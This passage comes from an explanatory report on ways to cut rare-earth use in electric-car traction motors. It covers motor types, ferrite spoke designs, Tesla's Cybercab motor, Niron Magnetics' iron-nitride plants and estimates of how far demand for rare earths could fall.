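The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Jack was not looking for a magnet and few people worked on Fe₁₆N₂ as a permanent magnet until this century. But Nd₂Fe₁₄B also had practical advantages. It survives sintering, so Sumitomo could adapt the milling, pressing and heating that manufacturers already used for samarium-cobalt magnets, and its anisotropy is so large that even imperfect grains give a useful coercivity. Developers of Fe₁₆N₂ had to find ways to make it at low temperature and then press it into a dense block without destroying it.

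A faster search would have saved little of that time, because the compound's structure was known from the start. AI could shorten the later work if it predicted how to process a compound as well as which compound to make. The DREAM project made a start on this with a program that also suggested processing conditions for each alloy.

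## Electric motors and magnet factories without rare earths

Carmakers can build motors with weaker magnets or with none instead of waiting for a new magnet compound, and several already sell cars with such motors. These motors usually take up more space or waste more energy than ones with NdFeB magnets.

### What the magnets do in a motor

A motor has a fixed outer part, the stator, and a rotating inner part, the rotor, which drives the wheels through gears. Alternating current in the stator's coils produces a rotating magnetic field, and the rotor follows it. In *Every EV Motor Type Explained*, Nedelea compares the rotor to a compass needle following a magnet moved around it. In most electric cars, the rotor contains NdFeB magnets. They need no power supply, which makes the motor efficient, and they produce a strong field from a small volume.

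Modern rotors also get torque from their steel. A magnetic field passes more easily through steel than through air or magnets, so a rotor with slots in it turns until its easiest path lines up with the field. Engineers call this reluctance torque. The total torque is

T = (3/2)p[Ψ·iq + (Lq − Ld)·id·iq],

where p is the number of pairs of magnetic poles and Ψ is the magnets' flux through the coils. The current has two components, id, which opposes the magnets, and iq, at right angles to it. The difference between the inductances Lq and Ld measures how much more easily the field passes through the rotor in one direction than in the other.

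A motor with four pole pairs might have Ψ = 0.08 Wb, Lq − Ld = 0.25 mH, iq = 400 A and id = 200 A (invented but realistic values). The magnets then contribute 192 N·m of torque and the steel 120 N·m, for a total of 312 N·m. With magnets half as strong, the total falls to 216 N·m, a loss of 31%. Raising id to 360 A would restore the lost torque, but the total current would be 20% higher and the heat in the windings, which depends on the square of the current, 45% higher. The additional current also opposes the magnets, so weak magnets with low coercivity are more likely to demagnetize.

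For years, carmakers have used reluctance torque to save magnet material. An engineering article titled *Niron Magnetics* reports that the magnets in Toyota's Prius shrank from 1.2 kg in 2004 to about 0.5 kg in 2017. General Motors used 30% less magnet material in the Chevrolet Bolt's motor than in the motor of its predecessor, the Spark.

### Motors without permanent magnets

The rotor of an induction motor contains metal bars joined by rings at both ends. The stator's field drives a current through the bars, and this current makes the rotor magnetic. The rotor has to turn slightly slower than the field, because at equal speeds the current would stop. The current wastes energy by heating the bars. But an induction motor spins with very little drag when it has no power, so it works well as a second motor that the car uses only occasionally. Audi's Q6 e-tron Quattro has an induction motor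 at the front for this reason and a permanent-magnet motor at the rear.

An electrically excited motor has current-carrying coils in its rotor instead of permanent magnets. Renault uses one in the Renault 5, partly to reduce its need for rare earths, and BMW uses them in its latest electric cars. At high speed, the motor's control software can weaken the rotor's field by lowering the current, whereas a permanent-magnet motor has to use current to oppose its own magnets. The disadvantages are that the coils consume power and need extra parts to supply it.

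Losing a few percentage points of motor efficiency can cancel the saving on magnets. If a motor's average efficiency were 90% instead of 93%, a car with a 60 kWh battery would need 62 kWh for the same range. At an assumed $100 per kilowatt-hour, the extra 2 kWh would cost $200, close to the $245 estimated earlier for a car's magnets at 2025 prices.

Switched reluctance motors have no magnets or coils in the rotor and rely on reluctance torque alone. They are cheap and sturdy, but Electric Autonomy's *Honda invests in Canadian start-up developing electric motors* (2025) lists noise, low torque for their size and poor efficiency as their historic faults. The start-up, Enedym, says it has solved all three. No mass-produced electric car appears to use such a motor for its main drive.

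| Motor | What makes the rotor magnetic | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| NdFeB | Rare-earth magnets | Audi Q6 e-tron Quattro, rear | Rare-earth supply |
| Induction | Current induced in metal bars | Audi Q6 e-tron Quattro, front | Heat and lower efficiency |
| Electrically excited | Powered coils | Renault 5 | Power for the coils; more parts |
| Switched reluctance | The stator's field, acting on shaped steel | Enedym's motors, in development | Noise; low torque for its size |
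| Ferrite | Ferrite magnets | Chevrolet Volt (2016), smaller of two motors | Weak magnets |

### Ferrite motors

Ferrite has a remanence of 0.4 T, about a third that of NdFeB, so swapping one for the other in the same motor would sharply reduce the motor's torque. Designers instead arrange ferrite magnets like the spokes of a wheel, with steel wedges between them. Each wedge collects the flux from the magnets on both sides and concentrates it at the rotor's surface.

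The gain follows from the geometry. In a rotor with a radius of 75 mm and ten poles, each pole occupies 47 mm of the circumference. If the magnets are 55 mm deep, every wedge collects flux from 110 mm of magnet face. With 0.3 T in the magnets, the flux density at the surface is

0.3 T × 110/47 ≈ 0.7 T,

before leakage, which is similar to the level in many NdFeB motors. But this takes a lot of ferrite. If the magnets are 10 mm thick and the rotor is 150 mm long, they weigh about 4 kg.

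A Cranfield University thesis, *Investigation of novel multi-layer spoke-type ferrite interior permanent magnet machines*, compared a motor of this type with an induction motor in the same frame. The ferrite motor could deliver 27% more power with 2–4% higher efficiency at a similar material cost. These were industrial motors, which have more room than a car's motor, but the result suggests that a motor with weak magnets can outperform one without magnets.

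The supplier Ferrstron is road-testing a 150 kW ferrite motor in a 2.3-tonne car. Schmidt (2026), in *150-kW-E-Motor ohne seltene Erden*, reports the company's own figures, which are that the raw materials cost 97.5% less and the motor takes up 155% more space. The cost figure can hardly apply to the whole motor, since a motor two and a half times as large needs more copper and steel. If it applies to the magnets, the saving would be about $240 per car at 2025 prices, minus the cost of the extra metal.

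Danyang Cui's doctoral thesis at University West in Sweden is more encouraging about performance. Evertiq's *Hennes forskning kan innebära slutet för sällsynta jordartsmetaller* (2026), published on 2 December, describes the work:

1. Cui analysed 185 battery-electric car models to find out what a ferrite motor would have to achieve.
2. She used computer simulations to design a motor with ferrite magnets arranged as spokes.
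3. She and student co-workers built a prototype in Trollhättan, and tests confirmed the simulations.
4. She compared the motor's climate impact with that of a conventional one over manufacture, use and disposal.

Cui concluded that a motor designed specifically for ferrite can perform similarly to one with neodymium magnets. Evertiq's article gives no torque, weight or efficiency figures for the prototype, so readers can't judge from it how close the two motors are. Manufacturing the ferrite motor had a larger climate impact, partly because weaker magnets can require more material and a heavier motor. But it used less energy over the driving cycle, possibly because a car spends most of its time at a small fraction of full power, when a strong magnet still causes losses in the steel. The ferrite motor had lower lifetime emissions in most of the regions Cui studied, though the result depended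 heavily on how each region generates its electricity.

Cui had no industrial partner. A manufacturer would still need to adapt the design to a particular car and test its reliability and service life. She plans to study the whole drivetrain next, including the inverter, gearbox and battery, which could change the energy comparison.

### Tesla's Cybercab motor

Tesla told investors in March 2023 that its next permanent-magnet motor would contain no rare earths. On 3 September 2026, it showed such a motor at an event in Austin for the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi. Elon Musk confirmed the next day that the motor contains no rare earths and said the car has the same range as it would with them. He called this extremely hard to achieve.

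Tesla has not disclosed what replaces the NdFeB magnets. An analyst quoted by the Chinese news site Jiemian (界面新闻) in *特斯拉无稀土电机落地* (2026) said the car's filing with the US Environmental Protection Agency lists a single 163 kW permanent-magnet motor. The motor therefore still has magnets, most likely ferrite. 快科技's *马斯克：Cybercab无人车驱动电机稀土用量归零 续航不打折* (2026) describes the replacement as seven to ten times weaker than NdFeB, although this description comes from the news site rather than Tesla. It is consistent with ferrite, which is roughly 7.5 to 11 times weaker than NdFeB based on the commercial energy products given earlier.

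The published size figures come from Sawyer Merritt, a Tesla investor, and Musk reposted and confirmed them. *特斯拉无稀土电机落地* (北京商报 [Beijing Business Today], 2026) reports Merritt's claim that the motor is 18% smaller and 25% lighter than "other top-performing motors". *Tesla создала электромотор без редкоземельных металлов* (Dexter, 2026) describes the same percentages as a comparison with Tesla's earlier motors, and adds that Tesla claims higher efficiency. The percentages mean little without a named motor for comparison. *特斯拉确认Cybercab驱动电机零稀土 体积缩小18%* (观点新媒体, 2026) notes that no outside engineer had taken the motor apart to check Musk's claims about rare earths and range.

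A ferrite motor could be smaller than its rivals even if Ferrstron's figure of 155% more space is correct. A motor's size depends mainly on its torque, and power is torque multiplied by speed. Producing 163 kW takes 259 N·m at 6,000 revolutions per minute but only 173 N·m at 9,000. A faster motor can therefore be smaller for the same power, with gears making up the torque at the wheels. Tesla may have done this and improved the windings and cooling, though higher speeds put more stress on the rotor and increase losses in the steel.

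The Cybercab's range is a poor test of its motor, because range depends on the whole car. 快科技 reports about 673 km from a 47.6 kWh battery, or 7.1 kWh per 100 km. That is around half of what an efficient electric car normally uses, so it is probably a raw laboratory result. The Cybercab also weighs only 1,412 kg. 快科技 doubts that the motor would suit a Cybertruck or even a Model Y, and Tesla has not announced it for any other car.

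The site's claim that Tesla could save about $1,000 per motor is hard to believe if it refers to the magnets alone. The site's own figure for the rare earths in a Model Y motor is about 520 g. At the February 2026 prices given earlier, these would cost around $120 and the complete magnets about $200. Any further saving would have to come from other changes to the motor.

Dow (2026), in the Electrek article *Tesla's new rare-earth-free EV motor is a big deal*, called the motor "some kind of an achievement" but thought it probably meant less than most readers would assume. He blamed much of the excitement on misunderstandings about rare earths, which are not especially rare. Neodymium, for instance, is about two thirds as abundant as copper. Cars without rare earths in their motors were already on sale, including the Renault 5 and cars with induction motors, which supports his caution. Tesla's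 advance, if its figures hold up, is a rare-earth-free motor that uses permanent magnets and is no larger.

### YASA and Eliro

YASA, a subsidiary of Mercedes-Benz, makes axial-flux motors, in which the rotor and stator are discs that face each other. The magnetic force acts at a large radius, so a thin motor can produce a lot of torque. Three of these motors give the new Mercedes-AMG GT 4-door up to 860 kW. *Axialflussmotor ohne Seltene Erden* (Kellerhoff, 2026) reported in August 2026 that YASA wants to remove the heavy rare earths first and the others later.

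The first step is close to what manufacturers have already done with conventional motors. Honda, for example, uses traction-motor magnets without heavy rare earths, according to its *Motor Materials Essential for Electrification*. The second step is much harder in a motor valued mainly for producing high power in a small space. Axial-flux motors also tend to have thin, flat magnets, which need high coercivity. Kellerhoff says it is still unclear whether YASA can match the present motors' power, efficiency and cost in volume production.

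Eliro Technology in Gothenburg says a new motor geometry can reduce the copper and rare earths in a motor by up to 50%, but it had not built a physical prototype as of October 2026, according to Evertiq's *Ny Chalmers-teknik kan halvera materialåtgången i elmotorer* (2026). Another compromise is to combine two kinds of magnet in one motor. *Design and Comparative Analysis of PM Traction Machines* (Shirsat and Kannan, 2026) simulates such a motor for electric trucks alongside a ferrite motor and an NdFeB one.

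### Niron Magnetics and Honda

Niron Magnetics, founded in Minneapolis in 2013, is the only company close to mass-producing a newer rare-earth-free magnet. Its material is iron nitride, which has very high magnetization but low coercivity. Niron Magnetics says its pilot plant in Minneapolis is already making magnets and sending samples to customers. The planned factories are far larger:

| Site | Planned capacity (tons a year) | Planned start | Status |
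|---|---|---|---|
| Sartell, Minnesota | 1,500 | 2027 | Under construction |
| Dothan, Alabama | 10,000 | 2029 | Announced 20 November 2026 |

Niron Magnetics (2026) celebrated the raising of its Sartell plant's steel frame on 10 September. The local radio station KNSI lists the plant's public support as a $52.2 million federal tax credit, a $10 million state grant and a $150 million loan through the Department of Defense. *Niron Magnetics announces $1.8B investment in Alabama, creating 700 jobs* (Sell, 2026) reports that the Dothan factory would cost $1.8 billion and create 700 jobs within five years. *Governor Ivey announces $1.8 billion Niron Magnetics investment* (Alabama Governor's Office, 2026) gives the factory's start date.

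If these are American short tons, the two factories could make about 10,400 tonnes a year, or 18% of the weight of the rare-earth magnets that China exported in 2025. The Dothan factory's cost, spread over ten years of full production, is about $20 per kilogram of magnet, before materials, energy and wages. NdFeB magnets cost about $82 per kilogram on the earlier estimate, so iron nitride could be cheaper per kilogram. But a customer might need more of it, and a new process rarely reaches full production immediately.

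Honda's investment, which Niron Magnetics (2026) announced on 9 September, is meant to help bring the magnets to market and expand production. Neither company disclosed the amount. Honda said it had "high hopes" for the technology, and Honda Xcelerator Ventures, the programme that made the investment, described cars and robots as potential applications. The two companies will also work on motor designs suited to iron nitride. Honda had already invested in Enedym, whose motors need no magnets, so it is backing more than one way of avoiding rare earths.

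Niron says its magnets are already used in products for data centres, cars, industry and consumer electronics, but the car products may not include traction motors, which drive the wheels. Adamas Intelligence's *Niron, MAHLE and AEM advance rare earth free motor technology* describes a supply agreement with the Japanese motor brand ASPINA for small brushless motors, stepper motors and fan blowers. These have requirements that are easier to meet than a traction motor's and could be a sensible first market.

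Traction motors are still at the prototype stage. At the CES trade show in January 2026, Niron showed a prototype electric-motorcycle motor with the Indian company MATTER, according to Electric Motor Engineering. It also showed prototypes with Bimotal for electric vehicles and robots, according to S&P Global's *CES 2026*. The carmaker Stellantis is also developing traction motors with Niron. As of early December 2026, no production car appears to have a traction motor with iron-nitride magnets.

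In Fastmarkets' *Niron Magnetics gets $25 million to develop rare earth-free magnet*, the consultant John Ormerod called iron nitride an unlikely choice for a traction motor because of its low anisotropy field.

Niron and its partners are designing motors around iron nitride's low coercivity. Business Wire gives the title of the Stellantis project as "Variable Flux Field Intensifying Motors Using Iron Nitride Permanent Magnets". In a variable-flux motor, the controller uses short pulses of current to make the magnets stronger for acceleration and weaker for high speeds, which is practical only if the magnets are fairly easy to remagnetize. In a field-intensifying motor, the rotor's steel is arranged so that the current that produces reluctance torque reinforces the magnets' field instead of opposing it. Low coercivity then does less harm, but the magnets still have to keep their magnetization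 through faults and sudden loads.

### How much demand redesign could remove

None of these projects appears to have used data that a computer extracted from papers. Ferrite has been on the market since the 1950s, and researchers knew the structure of iron nitride decades before Niron existed. Cui did use a large dataset, but it described cars, and she simulated the fields in a motor made of known materials. Tesla has not said how it chose its magnets.

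The possible saving in rare earths depends on traction motors' share of demand. The IEA puts this share at 9%, or about 8,000 tonnes a year, which implies a world total of roughly 89,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths. The table uses this total and the 520 g reported for a Model Y motor.

| Change | Reduction in world demand for magnet rare earths |
|---|---|
| One million Cybercabs a year replace cars with NdFeB motors | 0.6% |
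| Every traction motor uses 58% less magnet material, as in the Prius | 5% |
| Every traction motor uses no rare earths | 9% |
| The same in 2030, if the motors' share doubles as the IEA expects | 18% |

The second figure is probably too high, because many carmakers have already made some of this reduction. All of the figures could be too low if Benchmark's estimate of 37,000 tonnes for electric-car motors is more accurate. In that case, removing rare earths from every traction motor would reduce demand by nearly a third. The percentage saving would probably be larger for dysprosium and terbium, because traction motors need heat-resistant magnets and many other products do not.

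SMM, the metals price service, likewise expects the Cybercab alone to have little direct effect on rare-earth demand, but thinks the effect could grow if other carmakers copy the design, 北京商报 reported. They would have to do so quickly, because CITIC Securities forecasts that electric cars' demand for high-performance NdFeB magnets will grow by 19–20% a year from 2024 to 2028. At that rate demand would double in four years, so even if half of new traction motors used no rare earths by 2028, the other half would need as much NdFeB as all new motors did in 2024.
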